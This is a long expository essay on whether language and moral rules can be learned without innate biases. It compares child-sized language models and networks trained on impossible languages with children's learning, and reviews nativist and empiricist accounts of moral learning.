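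Training a model on artificial languages before English separates two stages that ordinary pretraining combines. The first stage corresponds to evolution and the second to childhood. Researchers can also test a proposed innate bias by writing it down as a prior, distilling it into the model, and measuring what it adds. The distilled prior covered abstract patterns in strings and no facts about English. The improvement therefore supports the view that learners need a prior, but leaves open whether that prior must be specific to language.

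### Children's learning curves beside the models'

A child learns these rules over a few years, as the number of words they have heard grows from about 10 million to perhaps 50 million. The next table compares children's scores, from experiments that Yang and colleagues collected, with the scores of the team's transformers. These transformers were trained on text that, like a child's input, still contained the direct evidence for the rules.

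| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children | Model, 10 million words | Model, 50 million words | Model, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 38% (up to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (up to 5 years 11 months) | 55.0% | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| Islands: relative clauses | 55% (3 to 4 years) | 93% (4 to 5 years) | 43.3% | 51.0% | 65.4% |
| Islands: adjunct clauses | 67% (3 years) | 78% (4 years) | 69.8% | 91.7% | 94.3% |
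| Binding | 58% (4 to 4½ years) | 89% (6 to 6½ years) | 53.4% | 62.1% | 73.1% |

The two halves of the table measure different things. In the question experiment, the children had to produce a whole question, so a child who knew nothing would score close to zero. The model only had to give the correct one of two finished sentences a higher probability, so a model that knew nothing would score 50%. The younger children's 38% therefore shows much more knowledge of questions than the model's 55%.

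Trends in the scores of children and models are easier to compare than the scores themselves. Children's scores for questions double in a little over a year, while the models' do not rise between 10 and 100 million words. For binding, the models' score was still rising, by 11 points between 50 and 100 million words, so they may simply be slower than children. Yang and colleagues say instead that the models level off at about 75%, while children reach about 90% by the age of six. Children's gains reflect growing up as well as learning from input.

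Adjunct clauses are the exception, as the models did very well on pairs such as *Who did he trust after seeing Jack?* and *Who did he trust Jack after seeing?* after training on 50 million words. This is the best evidence in PoSH-Bench that a general learner can acquire a disputed constraint from a child-sized amount of text. The evidence is not secure, because models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn adjunct and *whether* islands under a stricter test in a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite.

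### Challenged or refuted?

Yang and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the nativist claim. Bazin and colleagues, citing the same scores in the same year, say that such models have not refuted it. These conclusions are compatible because the papers address claims of different strength and use different standards for success.

Yang and colleagues challenge the claim that the input is too poor to support any of the right generalisations without innate syntax. They think it is enough to show that a network without built-in grammar does better than chance when the direct evidence is missing. They do not expect perfection, since children make mistakes too. They also grant that children learn more efficiently than their models and that the difference may come from biases the models lack.

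Bazin and colleagues dispute the stronger conclusion, drawn by Piantadosi and others, that language models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. A refutation would need a learner that reliably reaches the right rules from a realistic amount of language, and they find none. General BLiMP scores fall short of 90%, scores on disputed phenomena are lower still, and Yedetore and colleagues' networks tended to follow the wrong question rule. Models still need more text than any person could hear to score high. Bazin and colleagues add that these failures do not prove the argument correct either, since a better network might succeed.

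The evidence on questions supports Bazin and colleagues. Nativists want to explain why practically all children settle on the right rule, and a learner that picks the right sentence 54% of the time has not matched those children. Yang and colleagues have a better case on islands and binding. Their models extract something from child-sized text that a model counting five-word sequences does not, so the input contains more usable evidence than a strict version of the nativist argument allows. This does not refute the claim that a learner needs some bias to get from that evidence to an adult's grammar.

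One of Bazin and colleagues' supporting points is shakier. They say that child-sized models systematically prefer surface patterns to grammatical ones, and cite a test in which a network learns to sort sentences using examples that fit both a surface rule, such as "contains the word *the*", and a grammatical one, such as "contains an adjective". The network is then tested on which rule it learned, with scores from −1 (always the surface rule) to 1 (always the grammatical rule). They give scores of about 0 for ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, but Warstadt and colleagues, who ran the competition, list 0.29 after 10 million words and 0.47 after 100 million, both higher than Llama 2's 0.26. On those figures, at least one child-sized model had a moderate preference for grammatical rules, though most entries that year did not.

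Bazin and colleagues also argue that if networks learned as children do, training them on speech to children should help more than it does. They conclude that networks and children compute differently. This is a reasonable argument against treating BabyLMs as models of a child's mind, but it matters less for learnability, which does not require a network to learn as a child does. Speech addressed to children cannot be essential for people either, since Tsimane children in Bolivia, like Samoan and Kaluli children, hear very little of it.

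The failures may also reflect what text leaves out, such as sight and conversation. BabyLM has tried to add some of this, with one track for text paired with images and another in which a larger model gives feedback on what a smaller one writes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in the image track had beaten the organisers' baselines and that no entry in the feedback track had outperformed those trained on text alone. These are early attempts, and the image track drew only one entry in 2025. A captioned image also gives a model much less than a child gets when a parent holds an object and names it.

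## Artificial languages and the biases networks already have

A neural network that starts from random settings contains no rules of grammar, but like any learner it has a prior. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give a simple example. Suppose someone shows you a blue triangle and tells you it is a *blick*. The word could mean "triangle" or "blue thing", so if you then call a red triangle a blick, that choice comes from your own preference for shape.

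Researchers use artificial languages to find the biases networks already have. Some alter a real language until it breaks the patterns common to human languages, then check whether a network has more trouble learning it than the original. Others write miniature languages that fit two different rules and see which rule the network adopts.

### Languages that no child could learn

Many linguists hold that children could not naturally learn some imaginable languages, even though those languages would work for communication. Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa argued in 2023 that the rules of these impossible languages depend on the order of words rather than on phrases, such as a rule that the word for *not* always comes fourth in the sentence. They objected that language models can learn such languages too, so the models can't explain why human languages are the way they are. Chomsky,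 Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* the same year that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Chomsky has compared this to a theory of physics consisting only of the words "anything goes", which explains nothing because it fits every fact.

The evidence that people can't learn these languages is mostly indirect. Linguists know of no language with rules that count words, and nobody has raised a child on one. But adults can learn such rules when taught. In a 2003 brain-imaging study that Moro took part in, German speakers learned real rules of Italian or Japanese and invented rules that count words. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language, rose with their skill only for the real rules. So "impossible" means that people don't learn these rules the way they learn a language.

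There was less evidence about networks. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) noted in *Mission* that the critics had cited only one experiment. In that experiment, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained an older kind of network on distorted text, such as partly reversed sentences, and it still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

### Shuffles, reversals and counting rules

Kallini and colleagues took the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus and altered its sentences by a fixed recipe, a different one for each impossible language. They then trained GPT-2's smallest version from scratch on each language, five times over. The recipes were of three kinds:

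- **Shuffles.** One recipe scrambles every sentence at random. Another scrambles all sentences of the same length in the same way, so a learner could in principle undo it. Milder ones shuffle tokens only within groups of three, five or ten, or put all the tokens in even positions before those in odd positions.
- **Reversals.** The sentence runs backwards, either completely or from a randomly placed marker onwards.
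- **Counting rules.** *Cleans* becomes *clean*, and a marker for singular or plural appears four tokens, or four words, after the verb. In the control language the marker comes directly after the verb, much like an English ending.

They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the network is choosing between, so lower is better. Random shuffles were hardest, followed by the shuffles that depend on sentence length, and then the shuffles within groups, which got harder as the groups got larger. The reversed and counting languages came close to their controls, but unaltered English or its nearest equivalent always had the lowest perplexity. In a closer test of the counting rules, the networks learned to predict the marker in the right place, though less strongly than the control network. They were better at counting tokens than words, probably because they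 process text as tokens.

Kallini and colleagues present these results as curves. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for most of the same tests, run on about 10 million words. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
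|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +84% | +92% | +39% |
| Same shuffle for each sentence length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Even positions before odd | +30% | +15% | +10% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +33% | +13% | +1% |
| Marker four tokens after the verb | +8% | +0.2% | – |
| Reversed from a marker onwards | +10% | +7% | +3% |
| Fully reversed | +1% | −0.5% | – |

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think results of this kind support Chomsky. A random shuffle has no order to learn, and the shuffles that depend on length amount to a separate language for every sentence length, so any learner would struggle with them. They argue that a model of human learning should fail on all the languages that people can't learn, and that a single impossible language that it learns easily is enough to refute it. Full reversal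 seems to be such a language, but it is a poor test case because the words of each phrase stay together, in mirror image. The counting rules are closer to what Moro and his colleagues had in mind, and the small network does have a disadvantage with them, a considerable one when the rule counts words.

The handicap almost disappears in the larger models. Jia and colleagues think this is because larger models rely more on meaning and less on word order. But these models had already trained on 9 to 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before they were given any altered English. They only had to learn how to distort a language they had already learned, which is a different task from acquiring one. These results support Moro's objection as a claim about what trained models can learn, but they reveal little about the prior of an untrained network.

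### Other languages, other results

Kallini and colleagues altered only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on translations of the same sentences in twelve languages. In eleven of them, the network found the real language easier at every stage of training than any shuffled or reversed version. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But when the researchers pooled the languages, real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English shuffled in groups of three. The pooled comparison is a severe test, since no child has to choose between Russian and shuffled English.

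They also reordered the words inside noun phrases, for example into *books three the interesting*, an order that no known language uses. Perplexity was no higher than for the real languages. A rigid order is easier to predict than a real one, which has exceptions such as *a beautiful five days*. Perplexity therefore depends on both how well a network has learned a language and how predictable the language is. When the researchers instead compared pairs of sentences, networks trained on orders that exist in human languages had learned them more reliably than networks trained on orders that don't.

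Two papers from Imry Ziv and colleagues reach more negative conclusions. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) altered English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. Reversing part of each sentence made English, Italian and Russian harder. But swapping the first and third tokens of every sentence, which no human language does, made all four languages slightly easier. Later that year, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) tried six alterations on nine languages. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is close to chance.

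That total combines quite different results. The real language won in 8 of 9 cases against local shuffles, but in only 2 of 9 against full reversal and 2 of 9 against swapped tokens. Full reversal keeps phrases together, and swapping two tokens leaves most of a long sentence untouched, so there is little reason to expect either to make learning much harder for the network. Against the other four alterations, the real language won 24 of 36 times. Excluding cases after seeing the results is risky, and even 24 of 36 is far from the sharp line nativists draw between possible and impossible languages.

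Ziv, Lan and Chemla list technical differences that might explain why they disagree with Kallini and colleagues, including how they split text into tokens and how fast the network learned at the start. The computing time they report is also only enough for one training run per language. They reply that such choices shouldn't reverse the results of a method for measuring human-like biases. Their objection is reasonable, and other studies support it. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, found that starting with simpler sentences substantially changes the bias a network appears to have. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which also used one run per language, reports a final prediction error of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text, whereas Jia and colleagues found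 almost no difference.

The studies agree most about shuffled languages. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) observes that the hardest languages to learn are those that disrupt patterns among neighbouring words. Kallini and colleagues had proposed that networks have a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. This would explain why shuffling makes a language much harder to learn and full reversal does not, since reversing a sentence keeps every distance between words the same.

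### Which of two rules a network picks

Locality doesn't determine which auxiliary a network should move to the front of a question. McCoy and colleagues tested which one networks move, using a miniature English of 75 words. As in Yedetore and colleagues' later experiment, they trained the networks on questions that fit both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule, then tested them on statements where the rules differ. In another task, the networks had to put *my zebra by the yaks swam* into the present tense. The verb should agree with *zebra*, but the training examples also fit a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun.

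They tried several kinds of recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, and trained each a hundred times from different starting points. On the question task, scores ranged from 1% to 78% depending on details unrelated to grammar. On the tense task, all of these networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Only a tree-structured network, which combines words in the order given by a sentence's phrases, chose the right rule in both tasks. The table gives the median share of correct choices.

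| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 1% | 4% |
| Recurrent network, with brackets around phrases in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured network, with the wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured network, with the correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Despite its bias, the tree-structured network learned the first-auxiliary rule perfectly when the training examples clearly supported it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a preference for phrase structure probably requires a learner that processes language in phrases. The researchers gave the network the correct trees, so the result supports the need for a strong bias. It leaves open whether children must be born with knowledge of the trees, because they might work out the phrases from intonation or meaning.

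*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers also preferred word-order rules, and attributed their success with real grammar to the size of their training sets. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that the earlier results depended on the training objective, the task that determines which errors a network learns from. The earlier networks had learned only from their errors on the question. Ahuja and colleagues also trained transformers as language models, which learn from errors on every word of the statement and the question.

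They compared five objectives on up to five tasks, and only language modelling reliably led networks to learn the rules based on phrases. On English questions, the language models chose the right auxiliary about 75% of the time on average, and some runs reached 100%. A recurrent network also learned the right rule when trained this way, so the advantage wasn't limited to transformers.

The right rule emerged late in training. When one network was getting 30% of the crucial questions right, the researchers switched off some of its components and found a smaller network inside it that got them all right. Switching off different components left another that always followed the first-auxiliary rule. Both remained for the rest of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the right rule, they could no longer find the network that followed the first-auxiliary rule.

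To explain the preference in a subject-verb agreement task, Ahuja and colleagues used the Bayesian method of Perfors and colleagues, which weighs a grammar's simplicity against how well it fits the sentences. With 120 types of sentence, a phrase-structure grammar scored higher than a linear one, mainly because it was simpler, and the transformer followed the phrase-based rule. With only 12 types, a crude grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other scored highest, and the transformer showed no preference. So a general bias towards simple descriptions can lead to rules based on phrases when the language is varied enough.

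Learning to predict words may not be enough for a child to work out which auxiliary to move when forming a question. Ahuja and colleagues trained their network on sentences from a small, tidy grammar, including statements with a relative clause in the subject, which the network had to copy. Yedetore and colleagues first trained their networks to predict words in real speech to children, and those networks mostly chose the wrong auxiliary.

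### The dilemma about shared biases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a tension in the case against nativism. Empiricists want models to have more trouble learning impossible languages, as people do, because that would answer Moro and Chomsky. But they also want models without innate biases, to show that learning grammar doesn't require them. The more closely a model's biases match ours, the more it can explain about human language, but the less its success shows about what a learner without those biases could do.

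Nativists have the opposite problem. If Bowers and Mitchell are right that networks lack human biases, networks are the unbiased learners that Warstadt and Bowman's test requires. If a network then learned a disputed rule from a child-sized corpus, that would be strong evidence that children don't need an innate bias to learn it.

The proposed solution is that networks and people share a bias that isn't specific to language. This would still threaten what Ramsey and Stich call rationalism, the claim that the innate bias serves only language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, support this idea by contrasting McCoy's earlier networks with Ahuja's. Ahuja's networks had the same training data but a more realistic objective, and they learned the right rule.

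Information locality is clearly a general pressure. It could arise in networks because they predict each word from those before it, and in people because they have to process speech as it arrives. But it explains only why no language scatters related words at random, which was never in dispute, and not why no language swaps the first and third words of every sentence. Ziv, Lan and Chemla therefore set aside patterns that general pressures can explain, and reserve the word *impossible* for languages that violate biases specific to language.

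Simplicity is a better candidate, because it bears directly on the choice between the two question rules and isn't specific to language. The evidence for it is still limited to small artificial languages, and engineers may have favoured network designs that suit text, as Kodner and colleagues suspect. Researchers could check this by giving the same networks nested and linear patterns unrelated to language. If the preference for nesting appeared there too, it would be hard to call that preference a bias for grammar. Even then, a nativist could accept a general preference for phrase structure but argue that children need something more for islands and *wanna*, which the miniature languages of McCoy and Ahuja don't cover.

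## The moral version of the argument and how people learn moral rules

Moral nativists claim that children acquire moral distinctions nobody taught them, much as they acquire rules of grammar. The philosopher Susan Dwyer, the legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser developed this argument in the late 1990s and 2000s, modeling it on Chomsky's argument about language. They hold that an innate moral faculty lets children build a "moral grammar" from very little instruction. Philosophers call this comparison the linguistic analogy.

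### Two distinctions that parents seldom explain

Mikhail relies on judgements about cases such as the trolley problems, which Lopez (2018) describes in *Learning Moral Rules*. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can switch it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think this is permissible. In the other version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large person off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, although one person dies and five survive in both cases.

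These judgements fit the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when someone uses it as a means to a good end than when it is a side effect of pursuing that end. Diverting the trolley would save the five even if the sidetrack were empty, but pushing someone off the bridge saves them only because the trolley hits that person. Mikhail argues that to judge this way, people must keep track of ends, means, side effects and kinds of wrong such as battery. He finds it implausible that children learn to do this through instruction or experience.

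Dwyer's example is the difference between moral rules and conventions. Kicking a stranger is a serious offence. It is wrong because it hurts, and it would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it. Wearing pyjamas to the office is a minor offence, hurts nobody, and is fine if the boss permits it. Children begin to treat the two kinds of rule differently between the ages of two and three. According to Prinz's *Is Morality Innate?* (2007), Dwyer points out that parents don't explain the distinction, that they penalise breaches of both kinds of rule, and that children raised in very different ways all seem to end up with it.

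The moral argument has the same five steps as the grammatical one:

| Step | Forming English questions | Judging harm |
|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge | Speakers move the auxiliary of the main clause | People judge harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect |
| Rival generalisations | Move the first auxiliary | Judge actions only by how much harm results |
| Finite input | Crucial questions are rare | Parents hardly ever explain the difference |
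| Reliable success | Practically all children learn the rule | People in different cultures make similar judgements |
| Innate bias | Something specific to language steers the child | Something specific to morality steers the child |

### Is there a rule to learn?

The argument's first step is that people have certain knowledge, and the evidence for this is weaker for morality than for English questions. In *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Cushman (2014) accepts that the doctrine describes a consistent feature of people's judgements, but calls its effect "Lilliputian even by the forgiving standards of social psychology". The two trolley cases produce a much larger difference in judgements, but they also differ in other ways, such as whether the bystander has to touch the victim.

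Cushman adds that most psychological theories treat the doctrine as an accidental by-product of how the mind works. If those theories are right, children don't have to learn it, and finding it in people who were never taught it is no evidence for a moral faculty. The by-product might still depend on innate features of the mind, but those features would not be specific to morality.

Prinz has a similar doubt about Dwyer's example. He argues that the three marks of a moral rule, that breaking it is serious, harmful and wrong whatever the authorities say, don't match what people regard as moral. Taking the last cookie without offering to share is morally wrong but hardly serious, while going to work naked is serious although only a convention forbids it. Some people think it is morally wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, even though doing so harms nobody. In many traditional societies,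 people feel guilt or shame when they break rules about food and dress. Prinz accepts that every culture probably has some rules that people back with guilt and blame, and he thinks parents everywhere create such rules by penalising children.

### Correction and disagreement

Children get far more correction about conduct than about grammar. Prinz cites studies in which parents enforced moral rules with displays of power and appeals to rights, and conventions with reasoning and appeals to social order. Researchers have found such differences in Japan and India too. Other children may laugh at a child who comes to school in pyjamas, but they get angry at one who starts fights. A child could therefore learn Dwyer's distinction by copying how other people respond.

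This is a good reply to the claim that children have nothing to learn the distinction from, but the studies observed parents of three-year-olds, and children of that age already draw the distinction. Prinz assumes that parents treat younger children the same way, and offers a casual observation from a party with four children aged about eighteen months. The parents responded angrily when the children hurt each other, but never when they broke rules of etiquette.

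In *Moral Nativism*, Sterelny (2010) finds no persuasive version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for morality. He accepts that the ability to think about norms develops reliably in children and is probably an evolutionary adaptation. But he argues that it develops reliably because adults organise the environment in which children learn.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) cite an analysis of conversations in which parents rarely taught young children moral rules explicitly, and when they did, mostly used commands such as "no!" or "don't!". A child who hears "don't!" after grabbing a toy learns that this act was wrong, but still has to work out whether the rule also covers letting someone else grab the toy, or taking one from a stranger.

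Children learning grammar hear mostly permitted sentences and must work out which ones are forbidden, whereas children learning moral rules hear mostly about forbidden acts and must work out which ones are permitted. In both cases they need some way of deciding how far to generalise, though correction makes this easier for moral rules.

Dwyer might ask how a child who has been told off only for bullying knows that axe murder and embezzlement are wrong. Prinz answers that adults explicitly tell children not to harm others, and that this general rule covers new cases. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think where there is no such general rule, as with sexual morality or rules about rank. His answer requires every child to hear general rules like this, and the conversations that Partington and colleagues cite suggest such rules are uncommon. But hearing one general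 rule a few times may help a child judge many new cases.

Moral disagreement is a harder problem for nativists. Prinz lists practices that would horrify most readers. Among the Ilongot of Luzon, in the Philippines, a boy became a man by beheading an innocent person from the next village, and the women cheered him when he came home. In parts of the New Guinea highlands, killings have accounted for 20 to 35% of recorded male deaths. People within one country also disagree about capital punishment, spanking and violent sports. Prinz concludes that the only universal rule about harm is to avoid it unless there is a reason not to, which has no real content.

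Languages differ, as moral codes do, and Chomsky's followers don't take this as evidence against innate grammar. They argue that the innate part fixes the general form of a language and leaves the details open. Moral nativists can say the same about morality. Wide disagreement counts heavily against innate rules about who may be killed, but much less against an innate tendency to distinguish means from side effects. The parallel is limited, though, because neighbours who speak the same dialect hardly ever disagree about how to form a question but often disagree about right and wrong. It is therefore less clear what children reliably learn about morality. Universal agreement wouldn't show that moral rules are innate either. Prinz notes that most cultures have fire, weapons and marriage because people with similar minds face similar problems.

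### Narrow rules and wide rules

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his collaborators accept that children draw fine moral distinctions and try to show that general statistical reasoning could be enough to learn them. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) borrow the idea from research on how children learn words. Lopez, one of the collaborators, gives the example of three- and four-year-olds who apply a new word to dogs in general after hearing it used for one Dalmatian, but only to Dalmatians after hearing it used for three. They narrow the meaning because three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word meant "dog".

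This is the size principle at work. It can apply to moral rules because many of them come in a narrow and a wide version, with all the violations of the narrow one included in the wide one:

| Distinction | The narrow rule forbids | The wide rule also forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and allowing | Breaking a friend's toy | Letting the toy break when you could have prevented it |
| Intended and foreseen harm | Making a classmate cry to create a diversion | Setting off the fire alarm, knowing it will make a classmate cry |
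| Own group and everyone | Stealing from members of your own community | Stealing from outsiders too |

The third distinction exists in real moral codes. According to an ethnography that Partington and colleagues cite, the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers.

Suppose half of all violations of the wide rule about toys would be cases of letting a toy break. Each objection a child hears is then twice as likely to be about someone breaking a toy if the narrow rule is in force. One such objection doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule, and five multiply them by 32. The child can infer the narrow rule without anyone mentioning the difference between acting and allowing. This works only if adults would object to both kinds of violation under the wide rule. If they tend to overlook omissions anyway, the absence of objections to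 omissions is weak evidence for the narrow rule.

*Learning social rules* (2016) summarises the results of experiments in which people learned an unfamiliar rule from examples of others breaking it, then judged whether new cases broke it too. When the examples showed someone's action causing a certain kind of outcome, people extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes. They counted failing to prevent an outcome as a violation only if the examples had included such failures.

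Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that in the 2016 experiments a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone can't easily explain this inference, since one violation gives odds of only two to one in the example above. The participants probably already expected rules to be about actions, and a nativist could say that this expectation is innate.

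Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn it. Most of the rules we meet forbid doing things, so we come to expect the next one to do so too. Philosophers call such an expectation about a whole class of cases an overhypothesis. Ayars and Nichols tested whether people form overhypotheses about rules in three studies:

1. Participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think that a further rule also prohibited allowing.
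2. Participants learned either one or three rules against allowing an outcome. Those who had learned three were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way.
3. Participants read examples of laws that punish deliberate acts or of laws that punish accidents. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

The studies show that a few examples can shift people's expectation that rules are about actions, but not that people acquired this expectation from examples in childhood. An innate bias could be just as flexible. The proposal also raises the question of why most rules are about actions. Nichols's answer, according to May (2023) in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, is that such rules serve people's aims better, partly because they are easier to follow and enforce. May points out that a nativist would give much the same reason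 why evolution made the bias innate.

### Evidence from children

Those experiments used participants who had already spent years learning rules, so studies with children are more informative. Partington and colleagues tested 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. Participants saw violations of an unfamiliar rule, all committed by members of one of two made-up groups, and judged whether the rule applied only to that group or to everyone.

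Adults and children aged seven or eight took account of the statistical evidence, as the rational-learning account predicts. Children aged five or six mostly thought the rule applied to everyone, whatever the evidence. This result is a problem for the account as a general theory of moral development, because much younger children already have a subtle understanding of rules. The result doesn't refute the account, since children of three and four use the same kind of reasoning to learn what words mean. Some feature of the task may have hidden the five- and six-year-olds' ability.

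Participants of all ages also inferred that a rule applied to everyone more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference would. So people seem to favour narrow rules about *what* is forbidden and wide rules about *who* must obey. The size principle alone doesn't explain both preferences, and an overhypothesis may not help explain the second. Partington and colleagues observe that, across history and cultures, most rules don't apply to everyone. Learners who generalised from those rules should expect the next rule to apply to only some people too, unless the rules children hear about are unusually inclusive.

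Nichols's account may also predict too many narrow rules. May notes that much everyday wrongdoing consists of omissions and foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can allow for wide rules where learners have evidence for them, but children must then get that evidence only for the rules that are in fact wide. Researchers could help to test whether they do by counting how often parents object to carelessness, compared with deliberate harm, much as Legate and Yang counted crucial questions.

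Others doubt that people learn morality this way. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that morality isn't innate, but argues that the size principle and sensitivity to evidence aren't robust in moral thinking. Fu adds that a method that could teach someone moral rules need not be the one people use.

People also reject rules they were taught. May's example is the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people, which occurred across age groups and religious denominations. Many people loved and respected a child, friend or colleague who later came out, and couldn't reconcile this with their general disapproval of gay people. *Learning social rules* describes a related process, in which people ask what purpose a rule serves and notice, for instance, that the reasons for letting men vote apply equally to women. A learner who only inferred the scope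 of other people's rules would never do this. General reasoning might explain how people do it, so these cases are more a gap in Nichols's theory than evidence for nativism.

### What children and their caretakers talk about

Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, studied moral language in 44 collections of recorded conversation from CHILDES, with about 385,000 utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and 626,000 by their caretakers. They searched for roughly 2,000 words from a dictionary based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity, each with its opposite. About 250 adults judged whether each of 1,371 sampled utterances was about morality, to distinguish moral uses of a word, such as *is that fair?*, from other uses,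 such as a mention of a trip to the fair. The researchers used these judgements to label the rest automatically.

Words about care and harm, such as *help*, *hug* and *hurt*, came first and made up more than 95% of one-year-olds' moral language. Words about fairness and cheating became more common with age and passed 10% by age six. Words about authority reached 5% by age five, and words about loyalty never exceeded 2%. Words about purity were nearly all religious, such as *church* and *praying*, while words about its opposite mostly described things being dirty. An earlier version of the study, *The emergence of moral foundations in child language development*, reports that the results held across the children's gender, social class and race.

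Caretakers talked more than children about fairness and about dirt and disgust. Children talked more about cheating and said "it's not fair" more often than they said that something was fair. Ramezani and colleagues suggest that caretakers were trying to teach fairness. Caretakers also used words such as *should* and *must* much more often than children did.

The order in which the words appear isn't evidence for either side, and Ramezani and colleagues say they don't take a position on the nativist debate in their study. Care might come first because it is innate, because caretakers talk about it most, or because toddlers need a lot of help. The researchers give *help me* as an example of talk about care, and a one-year-old who says it is probably making a request.

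They also tested whether a simple program could learn about morality from these conversations. The program learned from the children's moral sentences and then classified adults' tweets as morally relevant or not. When its knowledge of word meanings came only from CHILDES, it was right 52% to 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When it used word meanings learned from much larger collections of text, it was right 62% to 63% of the time. Ramezani and colleagues call the improvement over chance remarkable, but the program was recognising moral topics, which is very different from judging whether an act is wrong.

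The count measures how often people use moral words, but adults convey much of morality without them. "Sweetheart, one's enough" is about fairness, and "Yes, you are going" asserts a parent's authority. About 31,000 utterances, or 3% of the total, contained a word from the dictionary. When the researchers applied their method to the rest, it labelled about 200,000 more as morally relevant. They treat that figure with caution because their human judges had seen only sentences containing dictionary words.

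A transcript also leaves out most of what Prinz saw at the party. The words *say you're sorry* look the same on the page whether the parent is furious or amused, and a child sent to the corner may hear very few words. Children also learn from what adults do, such as whether they share food or keep a promise. The recordings come from North American families and contain no conversations with other children or teachers, from whom children may learn more about loyalty. A low count for a topic is therefore weak evidence that children learn little about it.

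### Learning about people and learning from them

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) thinks the debate has neglected culture. In *Is morality a gadget?*, she distinguishes three sources of a person's abilities. Nature supplies information through the genes, nurture supplies what people find out for themselves, and culture supplies what they learn from other people. In West Africa, for example, children learn from adults how to remove the poison from bitter cassava by grating, washing and boiling it. A child who tried to discover the method alone would probably die of cyanide poisoning first.

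Heyes calls the last kind of learning "learning *from*" others, as opposed to "learning *about*" them. A child who hits a bigger boy and gets hit back has learned something about him. If she sees her mother's anger at a bully and comes to feel that bullying is wrong, she has learned from her mother, by taking on part of her mother's morality. This doesn't require explicit teaching, because adults "leak" their morality through emotional behaviour and choice of words, often without meaning to.

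On this view, the input to moral learning is richer than Dwyer and Mikhail suppose, because earlier generations have shaped it. Moral beliefs and practices can also change by cultural selection, as the successful ones spread. Heyes has argued that language and the ability to read other people's minds are "cognitive gadgets", which children build from older, inherited parts through social interaction. She says she has been unable to find out whether morality is one too.

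Heyes thinks part of the reason is that moral psychologists are biased towards nativism. They tend to treat anything that appears early as innate, even though infants learn very quickly. Other laboratories have replicated the best-known result suggesting that babies prefer helpful characters in only 37% of their experiments. Heyes also questions whether catching other people's emotions is an inborn reflex. Newborns cry more at recordings of their own crying than at another newborn's, which suggests that they have learned to link the sound with their own distress. Adults who grimaced while watching someone smile, or the reverse, began to react to smiles with grimaces after only 16 trials.

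These examples weaken the evidence for innate moral abilities without showing that the abilities are cultural. Newborns who learn from their own cries, for example, are not learning from other people. Heyes acknowledges that critics could accuse her of picking weak studies, and says that laboratory experiments and computer models can show only how children could learn morality. To find out how they actually learn it, researchers would have to observe what children experience in everyday life.

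### Three things that might be innate

"Morality is innate" can mean that people inherit particular rules, a tendency to learn certain kinds of rule, or a motive to follow rules, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Hauser suggested that people might inherit a readiness for specific rules, such as a ban on sex between siblings. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument supports this claim least, because rules about harm vary widely and adults do much to teach them. Even if every society shared a rule, showing that it is inherited would take further evidence, since people may have arrived at it independently.

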